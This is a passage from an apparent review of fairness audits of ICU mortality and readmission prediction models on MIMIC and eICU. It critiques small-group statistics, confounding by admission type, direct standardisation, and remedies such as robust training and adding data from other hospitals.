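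The data do not show whether the model is more or less sensitive for Black patients than for white patients. The best-supported ethnic gap is that the model flags patients in the "Other" category much more often, whether they die or survive. In this test set, 17.4% of them died, compared with 10.1% of white patients. The category may include patients with no recorded ethnicity, which would explain the high death rate. Since the model uses demographic details as inputs, it could have learned to associate the label with higher risk.

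The two white intersections in the table differ clearly in their false-positive rates, which are calculated from hundreds of survivors in each. The gap in sensitivity could be due to chance, because the smaller intersection had only 41 deaths. Age could explain the higher false-positive rate, because most people on Medicare are over 65.

The model's 50% cut-off also does not correspond to a 50% risk of death. Among white patients, the model flagged 227 who died and about 555 who survived, so 29% of those flagged died. When Röösli and colleagues tested the benchmark model on MIMIC-III at the same cut-off, 62% of flagged patients died. The two models' sensitivities at this cut-off are therefore not comparable.

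### How studies report very small groups

Saeed and Aldera (2026), in *Eigen-guided transformer*, predicted future creatinine levels in MIMIC-IV patients who had chronic kidney disease or were at risk of it. They tested for fairness on 697 patients, including 397 white, 123 Black, 87 Hispanic and 10 Asian patients. Their measure was mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual values, so lower is better.

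The abstract reports "equitable performance" because the largest ratio of errors between groups was 1.32. Saeed and Aldera calculated this by dividing the highest group error, 0.0115 for patients aged 50 to 80, by the lowest, 0.0087 for the 10 Asian patients. If one of those 10 predictions had been wrong by 0.3 on the model's scale, or about 0.4 mg/dL of creatinine, the error for Asian patients would have nearly doubled, going from the lowest of any group to the highest. The paper advises caution about this group, but it gives no intervals for any group and no limit above which a ratio would count as unfair.

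The errors in the fairness table also do not match the main result. Every group has an error of 0.0115 or less, but the paper reports 0.089 for MIMIC-IV as a whole. An overall average cannot be higher than the worst group's error, so the two figures must come from different patients, scales or calculations.

*An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* passes a group if its AUROC gap is at most 0.05 and its gap in the false-negative rate is at most 0.10. All 16 groups, defined by race, age, gender or insurance, pass. The paper gives no clinical reason for either limit. Ellen and colleagues used the same 0.05 limit.

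The test set has 62,285 hospital admissions. Its smallest racial group, Asian patients, has 1,966 admissions, far more than any minority group in the ICU audits. The paper gives an interval for the overall AUROC but none for the groups. If 18% of patients in each group were readmitted, as in the whole test set, the largest racial gap in the false-negative rate would have an interval from about −3 to 9.5 percentage points. That is just inside the limit, so the pass is justified. The largest AUROC gap, between two insurance groups, is 0.030, and its interval would extend to about 0.067, outside the limit. Both intervals assume that admissions are independent, although some patients have several.

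A pass also does not mean that the model works well. It misses between 37% and 41% of readmissions in every group.

Kakadiaris (2024), in *Evaluating the Fairness of the MIMIC-IV Dataset and a Baseline Algorithm*, tested a model that predicts whether an ICU stay will last at least four days. Many patients had no result for some laboratory tests, so she trained one version with the gaps left empty, one with them filled by the average value and one with them filled by the median. Overall accuracy was 82% or 83% for each version.

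| Missing values | Sensitivity, white patients (370 long stays) | Sensitivity, Black patients (60 long stays) | Sensitivity, Pacific Islander patients (1 long stay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left empty | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Filled with the average | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Filled with the median | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

Depending on this choice, the model's sensitivity for Black patients is equal to, lower than or higher than its sensitivity for white patients. The results show no consistent direction of disparity between the two groups, although Kakadiaris describes a consistent racial disparity in identifying long stays. Sensitivity for Black patients is based on 60 long stays, so each patient changes it by 1.7 percentage points, and the change from 0.48 to 0.58 comes from about six people.

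The racial breakdown covers only 1,832 of the 9,156 stays in the test set, so the groups are smaller than they needed to be. Kakadiaris included repeated stays and left it to future work to ensure that no patient appeared in both the training and test sets, so the model may have been trained on other stays by some test patients.

### Models that move between eICU hospitals

eICU has more deaths in each ethnic group, and its many hospitals make it possible to test whether a fairness result from one hospital holds at another. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, selected 70,126 stays at 179 hospitals. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with 14 inputs from the first 24 hours, including vital signs, laboratory results and age. Ethnicity was not an input.

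For the ten hospitals with the most stays, they trained a model on 1,631 stays from one hospital and tested it on 1,631 from another, repeating this for every pair with 100 random samples. They then grouped hospitals into four US regions and did the same with 5,000 stays from each. To have enough patients, they combined Black, Hispanic and Asian patients into one group and compared it with everyone else.

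| | Between hospitals, median (middle half of results) | Between regions, median (middle half of results) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.801 (0.778 to 0.832) | 0.804 (0.795 to 0.813) |
| Calibration slope (ideal value 1) | 0.853 (0.725 to 0.983) | 0.968 (0.904 to 1.018) |
| Gap in false-negative rate, ignoring direction | 9.3 points (4.6 to 16.8) | 4.0 points (1.8 to 7.4) |

The racial gap changed direction as well as size: some models missed a larger share of deaths in the minority group, and others missed a larger share among everyone else. Hospitals where a model had a good AUROC did not necessarily have a small racial gap, so Singh and colleagues recommend checking fairness separately whenever a model moves to a new hospital.

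Much of this variation could be chance. Suppose 6% of patients die, 16% belong to the minority group, as in eICU as a whole, and a model misses a quarter of deaths in both groups. A test sample of 1,631 stays would include about 16 deaths in the minority group, and chance alone would produce a median gap of about 8 points, or about 5 points with 5,000 stays. The observed medians of 9.3 and 4.0 are close to these. One of the ten hospitals had only 74 minority-group stays in total, and that hospital's results differed considerably from the others.

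The intervals for individual pairs of regions support the same conclusion. When a model moved from the Midwest to the West, the false-negative rate was 6.4 points higher in the minority group, but the interval ran from −7.7 to 17.4. Singh and colleagues also report a test that found this gap to be above zero (p = 0.00001). That test treats 100 overlapping samples of the same patients as independent, so more resampling would make the result look stronger without adding patients.

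Real differences between hospitals probably contribute too. Singh and colleagues ran an algorithm that infers possible causal links from data. It linked race directly to nine of the 14 inputs, four of which also varied directly with the hospital. If the relationship between ethnicity and an input such as blood pressure differs between hospitals, a model trained at one may fit some groups badly at another.

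Researchers at Microsoft and at Philips, which supplied the eICU data, reported much smaller ethnic gaps. In *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality*, van Schaik, Liu and colleagues (2021) audited a new generalised additive model for comparing ICUs. This type of model adds up a separate curve for each input. They set the cut-off at a 5% risk of death.

| Ethnicity in eICU | AUROC | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
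|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 0.922 | 85.0% | 16.5% |
| African American | 0.928 | 87.5% | 17.5% |
| Hispanic | 0.928 | 84.9% | 14.6% |
| Asian | 0.923 | 86.7% | 17.4% |
| Native American | 0.934 | 86.9% | 16.2% |
| Other/Unknown | 0.932 | 88.0% | 16.4% |

The largest ethnic gap in AUROC is 0.012. The gap between diagnoses is more than ten times larger, from 0.82 for patients admitted after a cardiac arrest to 0.96 for those with diabetic ketoacidosis. Differences in the mix of illnesses between ethnic groups could therefore produce an ethnic gap by themselves, as Pfohl and colleagues warn.

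van Schaik and colleagues give no group sizes or intervals, and they list sample sizes among the improvements they would like to make. Native American patients have the highest AUROC, but they account for fewer than 1% of stays in eICU, so the ranking of groups may not mean much. These are also averages over many hospitals. If a model misses more deaths among Black patients at one hospital and fewer at another, the average can look fair when neither hospital's result is.

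The same audit found a bigger problem in how ICUs record the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for consciousness. Staff sometimes enter 3, the score for a deep coma, for sedated patients they cannot assess. In the 5% of ICUs that recorded a 3 most often, an older model flagged 36% of survivors, compared with 15% in the 5% that recorded it least often. The new model reduced these rates to 18% and 10%.

### Audits of language models

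A large language model can estimate a patient's risk from a written list of measurements without any training on ICU data. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, using Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B. They gave it first-day data from 13,546 MIMIC-IV patients, of whom 1,965 died in hospital. Its AUROC was 0.806, compared with 0.866 for XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method they trained on other MIMIC-IV patients.

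They counted a gap of more than 5 percentage points in the false-negative rate as significant bias. That is half the limit in the readmission study, so the same gap could pass one audit and fail the other. They also tried three changes to the prompt. One told the model not to base predictions on age, sex or ethnicity, and another also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The third, which they call case prompting, added a similar past patient whose outcome the model had predicted wrongly, along with the correct answer.

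| Share of deaths missed | White | Black | Asian | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 25.1% | 19.3% | 24.3% | 33.6% |
| Told to ignore age, sex and ethnicity | 30.9% | 23.5% | 27.8% | 33.2% |
| Told to reason step by step as well | 22.1% | 17.5% | 21.7% | 25.7% |
| Case prompting | 25.3% | 24.8% | 22.2% | 27.5% |

With the basic prompt, the model missed a smaller share of deaths among Black patients than among white patients. Telling the model to ignore ethnicity widened that gap from 5.8 to 7.4 percentage points and made it perform worse for both groups.

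Case prompting reduced the gap between Black and white patients to 0.5 points because the model missed more deaths among Black patients (24.8% instead of 19.3%), not because it improved for white patients. Zhang and colleagues present it as the best method because of the smaller gap. This result would look like progress in an audit that reported only the size of the gap.

The overall results for case prompting are also inconsistent with the results by group. The reported overall sensitivity is 85%, so the model missed 15% of deaths, yet it missed at least 22% in every ethnic group. Until someone resolves this, the claim that case prompting improves both accuracy and fairness is doubtful.

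The test set had only 154 Asian patients. At the overall death rate, about 22 of them would have died, so each missed death moves the group's false-negative rate by about 4.5 points, nearly the whole 5-point limit. Asian patients were 1.1% of this cohort, compared with 3.0% in the MIMIC-IV cohort of Ellen and colleagues, which suggests the two teams grouped the database's ethnic categories differently.

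Zhang and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on MIMIC-IV and on data from another hospital system. GPT-4 had smaller gaps between demographic groups than GPT-3.5 and the traditional models, but it was much less accurate than the traditional models, and small gaps are easier to achieve when a model predicts poorly for everyone.

Many audits of medical language models avoid the problem of small groups by changing only the patient's stated ethnicity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) lists several. In one, researchers gave ChatGPT the records of 100 visits by patients with HIV, submitting each record four times with only the race or ethnicity changed, and compared the text it produced. In another, Purkayastha and colleagues found that adding demographic details to medical exam questions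 changed 20.3% of the answers across six models.

With this method, 100 records give 100 direct comparisons for every ethnicity, however few patients of that ethnicity the hospital treated. It also works without any recorded deaths. But it measures only whether the ethnicity label changes the model's predictions. A model could give the same prediction for every label and still be less accurate for Black patients, for example because it interprets their creatinine levels incorrectly.

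*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) looks for representations of race inside two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, using summaries of hospital stays from the MIMIC-IV clinical notes. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many individual features, to search for features that predict a patient's race. They found one associated with Black patients in each model. This shows that the models can detect race from the text of a record, but testing whether this makes their predictions worse for Black patients requires data on patients with known outcomes.

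## Audits by admission type

The audits described so far mostly compare patients by ethnicity, age, sex or insurance. Admission type matters too, because a model may work worse for patients admitted in a particular way, such as for a planned operation. Ethnic groups also differ in how they come into hospital, so a gap in model performance between two groups may partly come from their different mix of emergency and planned admissions.

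### The case for auditing admission type

Admission type is worth auditing, even though discrimination law does not protect it as it does race and sex, because a model's overall performance can easily hide a failure in one type. In the MIMIC-IV cohort of Tan and colleagues, 84% of patients were emergency admissions and 13% were elective, so a model could perform badly for elective patients without changing the overall result much.

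A patient's route into hospital also affects which measurements a model receives. *The effect of treatment and clinical course during Emergency Department stay* recalculated APACHE IV using measurements from the emergency department as well as the ICU. The median predicted risk of death rose from 10% to 13%, probably because treatment had already improved patients' condition before the ICU measurements. The score overpredicted deaths both with and without the emergency department measurements.

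Severity scores can also fit one admission type worse than another. *Feasibility of transitioning from APACHE II to SAPS III as prognostic model*, a study of 3,333 admissions to a Brazilian ICU, tested how well the two scores predicted deaths in the unit. The only poor fit was for APACHE II among elective-surgery patients in one part of the data.

Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, argue for routine reporting of model performance by medical as well as demographic group. Their model of transplant failure had an AUROC of 0.98 for patients with organs from living donors and 0.93 for those with organs from deceased donors. Donor type is not a protected characteristic, but doctors would want to know about this difference. They propose that each model should come with a list of its performance in each group, similar to the leaflet in a medicine packet.

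The main objection to treating a performance gap as unfair is that some patients are harder to predict. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* reports on a mortality model for 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The model's AUROC was 0.86 for circulatory diseases but 0.75 for a group of mostly palliative-care patients. Many palliative patients are close to death, which makes those who die harder to distinguish from those who survive, so a lower AUROC is not evidence that the model treats them unfairly. Elective patients may be hard to predict because the complications that kill them begin after the first day's measurements. Roller and colleagues accept that equal performance may not be feasible and that a gap may have medical causes.

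This objection is stronger for AUROC than for calibration. A model that can't tell which elective patients will die can still predict the right number of deaths among them, so the difficulty of telling them apart doesn't explain a wrong average. Training a model only on elective patients can also test the objection. If that model ranks them better than the general model does, the problem lies in the general model.

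### FAMEWS

The most detailed audit of ICU patients by medical group is in *FAMEWS* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2024). The paper presents an open-source tool for auditing early-warning systems, which raise an alarm when a patient is likely to deteriorate. It tests the tool on a model that predicts circulatory failure within 12 hours, using HiRID, a public database of ICU patients from Bern, Switzerland. The test set had 5,086 patients, of whom 1,173 had at least one circulatory failure.

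The published audit mentions admission type as a useful grouping but does not compare emergency with elective patients. It groups patients by sex, age, medical reason for admission, and whether they were surgical patients. The surgical group may combine planned and emergency operations, which could make a problem in one harder to detect.

Besides ordinary accuracy, FAMEWS measures event-based recall, Hoche and colleagues' term for the share of failures preceded by at least one alarm. It uses this measure because one correct alarm is enough to warn staff. It also measures how early the first correct alarm came. Other stages compare the variables that define the outcome, the inputs the model relies on most, and how often staff took key measurements.

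The table compares each group with all other patients. A positive gap means the model did better for the group.

| Group | Patients | Patients with a failure | Gap in event-based recall (percentage points) | Gap in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular | 1,891 | 666 | +8.1 | −0.045 |
| Neurological | 1,468 | 92 | −34.6 | +0.023 |
| Gastrointestinal | 522 | 151 | +2.0 | −0.011 |
| Metabolic | 98 | 19 | −8.8 | +0.019 |
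| Surgical | 2,279 | 541 | +0.5 | −0.002 |

The model gave an early alarm for only 48% of circulatory failures in neurological patients. When a failure began 6 to 12 hours into the stay, the first correct alarm also came about four hours later for them than for other patients. Difficulty of prediction does not explain this gap well, because the model's AUROC was slightly higher for neurological patients than for everyone else. The model ranked them well but gave them low scores, so few crossed the cut-off used for all patients. A lower cut-off for this group would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms.

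The outcome definition may be part of the problem. Circulatory failure is defined partly by blood pressure, and the neurological patients' typical blood pressure was 14 mmHg higher than other patients'. Doctors often keep it high on purpose after a brain injury. Hoche and colleagues suggest asking clinicians whether the definition suits these patients.

The surgical gaps are tiny, but the tool marks several as significant. Like the test in the eICU study by Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara, it treats 100 resamples of the same patients as independent, so almost any difference comes out significant. The metabolic gap is also marked significant, with a p-value around 10⁻¹³, but only 19 metabolic patients had a failure, so chance alone could move the result by about 20 points in either direction. The neurological gap is much too large to be due to chance.

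FAMEWS also corrects for how common the event is, which would matter in a comparison of elective and emergency patients because fewer elective patients die. Precision, another name for the positive predictive value, tends to be lower where events are rarer. The tool multiplies the false alarms in the group with fewer events by

$$s = \frac{1/p_{\text{high}} - 1}{1/p_{\text{low}} - 1}$$

where the two values of *p* are the event rates in the two groups. If events occur 5% of the time in one group and 10% in the other, *s* is 0.47, and a precision of 40% in the first group becomes 58%. In the Swiss audit, the correction removed the neurological patients' disadvantage in precision. Hoche and colleagues question whether it is always appropriate, since staff have to deal with the alarms they actually get.

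The tool should transfer to MIMIC-IV fairly easily, because users define their own groups and Hoche and colleagues also tried it on MIMIC-III. For a mortality model that makes one prediction per patient, an auditor would drop the alarm-timing stages. The results transfer less well because they come from one model that predicted a different outcome in one country, but they are a reason to check sensitivity at the chosen cut-off as well as AUROC.

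### Few audits on MIMIC-IV or eICU

No published audit of either database seems to directly compare a model's performance for emergency and elective patients. Meng and colleagues, *Beyond Demographic Balance* and *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* all compared patients only by demographic group and insurance. Meng and colleagues' review of earlier MIMIC-III work lists much the same attributes. Roy and colleagues warn against auditing only race and sex, but the 15 attributes in their synthetic benchmark are all demographic or social.

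Tan and colleagues trained and tested models separately on emergency, elective and urgent patients, but their MIMIC-IV results mainly concern how accuracy changes when they add training data from another admission type.

The closest substitute is an audit by type of ICU. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction* (2026) tested a model on 9,806 MIMIC-IV patients. AUROC ranged from 0.857 to 0.924 across unit types, 0.878 to 0.914 across ethnic groups, and 0.853 to 0.955 across age groups. Unit type overlaps with admission type. For example, patients who have planned heart operations usually go to a cardiac surgery unit. But most units take both planned and emergency patients, so these figures can't show which of the two groups the model performs worse for.

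### Sorting the types into groups

Deciding which patients count as elective is one obstacle to such an audit. MIMIC-III had four admission types: elective, urgent, newborn and emergency. MIMIC-IV has nine, which MIMIC's code list (2022) names without defining, and Tan and colleagues do not say how they grouped the nine into three.

*Claim Admission Type Code*, a US billing reference from the Medicare agency CMS, defines an emergency as a patient who needs immediate intervention for a severe, life-threatening or potentially disabling condition. An urgent patient needs immediate attention and generally gets the first suitable bed. The two definitions are close, and ACDIS, an association for clinical documentation specialists, says that hospitals do not apply the rules consistently. According to ACDIS's *Q&A*, transfers from other hospitals usually count as urgent. An audit that treats urgent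 patients as "not emergencies" may therefore group very ill transfer patients with people admitted for planned surgery.

Same-day surgery is the easier of the ambiguous types to classify. It probably belongs with elective admissions, because the name suggests that the patient arrived on the day of a scheduled operation. Only about 3% of MIMIC-IV hospitalisations have the type ELECTIVE, so leaving out same-day surgery would lose many planned operations.

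The four observation types, which cover about a quarter of hospitalisations, are harder to classify because their labels do not show how urgently a patient came. Two other columns in the MIMIC *admissions* table can help, since they record when the emergency department registered the patient and where the patient came from. An observation patient with a registration time came through the emergency department. One who came from a recovery room after day surgery probably had a planned procedure that did not go as expected.

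Some patients will still not fit clearly into one group, so an auditor should run the analysis twice, placing these patients in a different plausible group each time. Their placement matters most when a group is small. Tan and colleagues had 155 Black elective patients, and moving 7% of their Black emergency patients into the elective group would double that number.

In eICU, an auditor has to build an equivalent of MIMIC-IV's admission type from the surgery and admission-source fields described earlier. Planned surgery is the only group that can be identified reasonably well in both databases. In MIMIC-IV it would consist of same-day surgery patients and elective patients who had an operation before reaching the ICU. Comparing planned surgery with all other admissions is cruder than comparing emergency, urgent and elective patients, but a difference between the databases would be less likely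 to come from differing definitions.

### How admission type distorts ethnic comparisons

In the cohort of Tan and colleagues, 92.6% of Black patients and 83.3% of white patients were emergencies. Suppose a model wrongly flags 25% of surviving emergency patients and 5% of all other survivors, whatever their ethnicity. If survivors have the same mix of admission types as all patients, the false-positive rates are

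$$\text{Black: } 0.926 \times 0.25 + 0.074 \times 0.05 = 0.235$$

$$\text{White: } 0.833 \times 0.25 + 0.167 \times 0.05 = 0.217$$

The audit would show a gap of 1.9 percentage points even though the model treats Black and white patients identically within each admission type. If 10% of patients died, this gap would be statistically significant in a little under half of audits of the whole cohort.

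The distortion equals the difference in the share of emergencies (9.3 points) multiplied by the difference in false-positive rates (20 points), or about 1.9 points. Admission type can therefore explain only small ethnic gaps in this cohort. A 5-point gap between Black and white patients would require a false-positive rate 54 points higher for emergencies than for other admissions.

The grouping matters here too. If urgent patients had the same 25% rate as emergencies, the gap would fall from 1.9 to 1.6 points.

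Admission type distorts AUROC in a different way, because AUROC also compares patients with different admission types. For example, suppose that 12% of emergency patients and 3% of others die, and that a model uses only admission type. Within each type the model can't rank patients, so its AUROC is 0.5 for both ethnic groups. Across all types, its AUROC is 0.57 for white patients and 0.53 for Black patients, because white patients have a more even mix of admission types and the model can therefore rank more pairs of them. The effect would probably be smaller for a model that uses vital signs and laboratory tests.

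### Direct standardisation

Direct standardisation removes the distortion by giving both groups the same mix of admission types. The auditor calculates the error rate for each ethnic group within each type, then averages these rates using one set of weights:

$$\text{standardised rate for group } g = \sum_k w_k \, r_{gk}$$

Here *r* is the error rate for group *g* in admission type *k*, and *w* is that type's share of a standard population, such as the whole cohort. In Tan and colleagues' cohort, the weights are 0.837 for emergency admissions and 0.163 for all other admissions.

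The table applies these weights to two invented models, the one above and a second that differs only in wrongly flagging 28% of surviving Black emergency patients instead of 25%. The gaps are calculated from unrounded rates.

| | Black | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, unadjusted | 23.5% | 21.7% | 1.9 |
| First model, standardised | 21.7% | 21.7% | 0 |
| Second model, unadjusted | 26.3% | 21.7% | 4.6 |
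| Second model, standardised | 24.3% | 21.7% | 2.5 |

Standardisation removes the whole gap for the first model, but for the second it leaves the 2.5 points that come from the model's different treatment of Black emergency patients.

When an audit averages a measure across admission types, it should weight each type by its number of survivors for the false-positive rate and by its number of deaths for sensitivity. For AUROC, an auditor can calculate a value within each type and average those values, which leaves out comparisons between patients of different types.

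Small groups are a problem, particularly for sensitivity. If 10% of patients died, there would be about two deaths among the 17 Black urgent patients. One missed death would then change the standardised sensitivity for Black patients by about 1.4 points, compared with 0.4 points for the unadjusted figure. A 20% test set would probably contain no such deaths, so there would be no rate to standardise. The auditor would have to merge urgent patients with another admission type, which again raises the question of where they belong.

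A standardised rate is an average, so it can hide gaps in opposite directions. If a model flags too many Black emergency patients and too few Black elective patients, the two errors may cancel out. It's safer to publish the rates for each admission type as well.

### When adjustment hides a disparity

A confounder influences both of the things being compared. Admission type cannot influence ethnicity, so it is not strictly a confounder, but ethnicity may influence admission type. If Black patients have more trouble seeing a specialist or getting a planned operation, more of them will arrive as emergencies when their illness becomes severe. Admission type is then one of the steps by which unequal access leads to more false alarms, and adjusting for it removes that step from the measured disparity.

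In the first hypothetical model, the unadjusted gap of 1.9 percentage points means about 39 extra false alarms among roughly 2,100 Black survivors. Standardisation reduces the gap to zero, but those patients still had false alarms.

The standardised gap shows whether the model treats ethnic groups differently when patients are admitted the same way, which a developer needs to know to fix the model. The unadjusted gap shows how the model's errors are distributed across ethnic groups in practice. A hospital deciding whether to use the model needs both, because changing the model would not correct unequal access to planned care.

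Some evidence suggests that the route into hospital differs by ethnicity. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) studied emergency department visits from 2011 to 2019 and found that Black patients were more likely than white patients to have a long stay before admission, but not before discharge, after adjustment for vital signs and diagnoses. Black patients made up 26.2% of the MIMIC-IV emergency department cohort in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, compared with 9% of Tan and colleagues' cohort.

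That difference could arise because Black patients have less access to other care and so rely more on the emergency department. They may also live closer to the hospital, or come to the emergency department with less severe illness. The figures aren't enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

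## Experiments that change the training data or the model

Researchers have used the MIMIC databases and eICU to test many remedies for models that serve one group worse than others. Some remedies change which patients a model learns from, and others change how it learns or correct its predictions afterwards. Each team trains a model with and without the remedy, then compares the two versions in each group.

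Testing both versions of a model on the same patients removes some of the noise, because neither gets harder cases than the other. But remedies tend to have small effects, often one or two percentage points of accuracy, and the smaller ethnic groups rarely include enough deaths to detect a change that small.

### Training for the worst-served group

In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried a range of remedies on three databases. They used data from the first 48 hours of an ICU stay to predict deaths among 21,139 patients in MIMIC-III and 30,680 in eICU. They also predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions for 212,140 hospital patients at Stanford.

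The usual way to train a model is to minimise its average error over everyone, which gives small groups little influence. The team tried four alternatives:

- training a separate model for each group
- drawing equal numbers of patients from each group at every training step
- training many models and keeping the one that did best for its worst-served group
- distributionally robust optimisation, which keeps raising the weight of whichever group the model currently serves worst

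On both ICU databases, ordinary training on all patients did best overall, for the worst-served group, and for each group separately. There were a few exceptions at Stanford, where, for example, drawing equal numbers from each group cut the calibration error for Black patients from 0.65 to about 0.30 percentage points. With so many comparisons, a few improvements could have come from chance.

Pfohl and colleagues compared only Black, white and "other" patients in MIMIC-III and eICU, and "other" combined Hispanic and Asian patients with those of unknown ethnicity. A remedy that helped only Asian patients would therefore have been hard to detect. The team also acknowledges that small groups made some estimates imprecise, so the study is better at ruling out large benefits than small ones.

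Another approach penalises a model during training for differences between groups. In a poster on a large study, Pfohl (2020) reported that such penalties made clinical models less accurate and created calibration differences between groups. A model can reduce the penalty by getting worse for the group it served well, without improving for any other group.

If a new training method doesn't help, the other option is better data. Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting data on more patients from the worst-served groups, or measuring more about each patient. According to Meng and colleagues, an earlier MIMIC-III study by Chen and colleagues made the same argument.

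### Adding patients from other sources

A hospital that has used all its own records can get more only from elsewhere, where patients and record-keeping differ. Tan and colleagues tested whether such data help. In eICU, they treated each of the 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 stays as a separate source. In MIMIC-IV, the sources were the three merged admission types.

For each source, they trained a baseline model on 1,000 patients and tested it on 400. They then added 1,000 patients from another source to the training set and measured the change in accuracy on patients from the original source. As a control, they instead added 1,000 more patients from the original source. In another experiment, they added only the patients of one ethnic group, up to 1,000. They ran the eICU experiments with logistic regression, boosted decision trees and an LSTM.

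Accuracy here is the share of patients whose outcome the model predicts correctly. It is a weak measure for mortality prediction because most patients survive. If 10% of patients die, a model that predicts everyone will survive is 90% accurate.

In eICU, adding training data often helped some patients and hurt others. At hospital 458, adding patients from any source raised accuracy overall and for Black and white patients, but lowered it for the "other" group in nearly every case. At hospital 420, accuracy rose for white patients but sometimes fell sharply for Black patients. Adding patients from the same hospital generally helped, but there was usually another hospital whose patients helped more.

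#### Balancing and matching

Tan and colleagues tested three rules for choosing which source to add. The first picks the source with the highest share of patients from the group that needs help, and the second picks the source with the largest number of them. The third picks the source whose patients most resemble those the model will be used on. To measure resemblance, the team trained a classifier to tell the two sources' patients apart. An average score near 0.5 means the classifier cannot distinguish them, and a score near 1 means it easily can.

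In eICU, none of the three rules predicted which additions would help logistic regression or decision tree models. With the LSTM, all three did so for Black patients but for no other group. Three rules, three types of model and three ethnic groups give up to 27 tests, so one or two significant results would be unsurprising even if the rules had no predictive value.

The MIMIC-IV evidence against balancing is much weaker. It comes from only nine combinations of three admission types to test on and three to add. Across these, the correlation between the change in a group's share of the training data and the change in its accuracy ranged from −0.62 to 0.58, depending on the group, and none was significant. With nine points, a correlation has to exceed 0.67 to be significant, and the test would reliably detect only a true correlation of about 0.8 or more. The paper also gives MIMIC-IV correlations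 for the number of patients added, but these use the same accuracy changes, so they aren't separate evidence.

#### Mean discrepancy

Tan and colleagues then looked at how often the model predicts the outcome in each group. Mean discrepancy is the difference between the share of patients the model flags and the share who have the event. Among *n* patients, it equals

$$\text{mean discrepancy} = \frac{|\text{false positives} - \text{false negatives}|}{n}$$

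For example, suppose that 10 of 100 patients die and a model flags four, three of whom die. It has one false positive and seven false negatives, so its mean discrepancy is 6% and its accuracy is 92%. Accuracy cannot exceed 100% minus the mean discrepancy, here 94%, because each percentage point of discrepancy requires at least one error per 100 patients.

In eICU, adding data that reduced a group's mean discrepancy tended to raise accuracy for that group, and the correlation was significant. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend adding the source that most reduces the group's discrepancy.

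Some of this correlation is built into the definitions. If a model flags few patients, nearly all of its errors are missed deaths. Its mean discrepancy is then almost equal to its error rate, so one cannot fall without the other. A model can also have a low discrepancy and still predict badly. If 10 of 100 patients die and the model flags 10 patients who survive, its discrepancy is zero even though it missed every death.

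The rule is also hard to apply. A hospital can calculate the discrepancy only for patients whose outcomes it knows, and it needs enough of them in the target group to get a stable figure. If it uses the same patients to choose the source and to measure the improvement, it will overestimate the improvement.

#### Results with and without recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's predicted risks to match observed outcomes. Tan and colleagues used isotonic regression, fitted on 200 patients kept out of training. It fits a step function that can only rise, so it never reverses the order of two patients' predicted risks. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst source in eICU.

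| | Black | Black, recalibrated | Other | Other, recalibrated | White | White, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best source | +4.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +8.7 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| Median source | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Worst source | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −13.0 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

Recalibration helped white patients whichever source the team added. The paper's conclusion that combining recalibration with added data gave the best results and improved the worst cases is true for white patients, but recalibration made the worst case worse for the two remaining groups, by almost 10 points for "other" patients. A likely reason is that a sample of 200 patients includes few from a small group and, if 10% of patients die, only about 20 deaths.

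Tan and colleagues conclude that choosing good data matters more than recalibrating. Their main evidence compares the best source without recalibration to the worst source with it, and almost any method would look bad in that comparison. Comparing medians is fairer, and by that measure recalibration looks slightly better for Black and white patients and slightly worse for the rest.

#### What 400 test patients can show

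In six of the 12 eICU hospitals, a random sample of 400 patients would include fewer than 30 Black patients. It would include about seven at hospital 199 and six at hospital 338, so one prediction could change the group's accuracy by 14 to 17 percentage points. At hospital 420, where accuracy for Black patients sometimes fell sharply, the sample would include about 18. The team averaged its results over five splits of the data, which reduces the noise, but the group is still small at a hospital that treated only 41 or 42 Black patients.

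Group size also affects the best and worst cases in the table. For Black patients without recalibration, the best source added 4.2 points, the worst subtracted 4.1, and the median had almost no effect. The highest and lowest of a dozen noisy results would show a similar pattern even if no source made any difference.

Accuracy for "other" patients at hospital 458 fell with nearly every source, so these results look more consistent. But each change is measured against the same baseline model, tested on about 21 such patients. If that model happened to do well on them, almost every later model would look worse.

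The paper's tables also give conflicting ethnic group labels for the MIMIC-IV results. The table below uses the labels that make the group results average out to the overall figure. Changes are in percentage points.

| Tested on | Patients added | All | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elective | Elective | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Elective | Emergency | +0.1 | −0.1 | +1.0 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
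| Elective | Urgent | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Emergency | Elective | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Emergency | Emergency | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | +2.0 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Emergency | Urgent | −0.1 | −2.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
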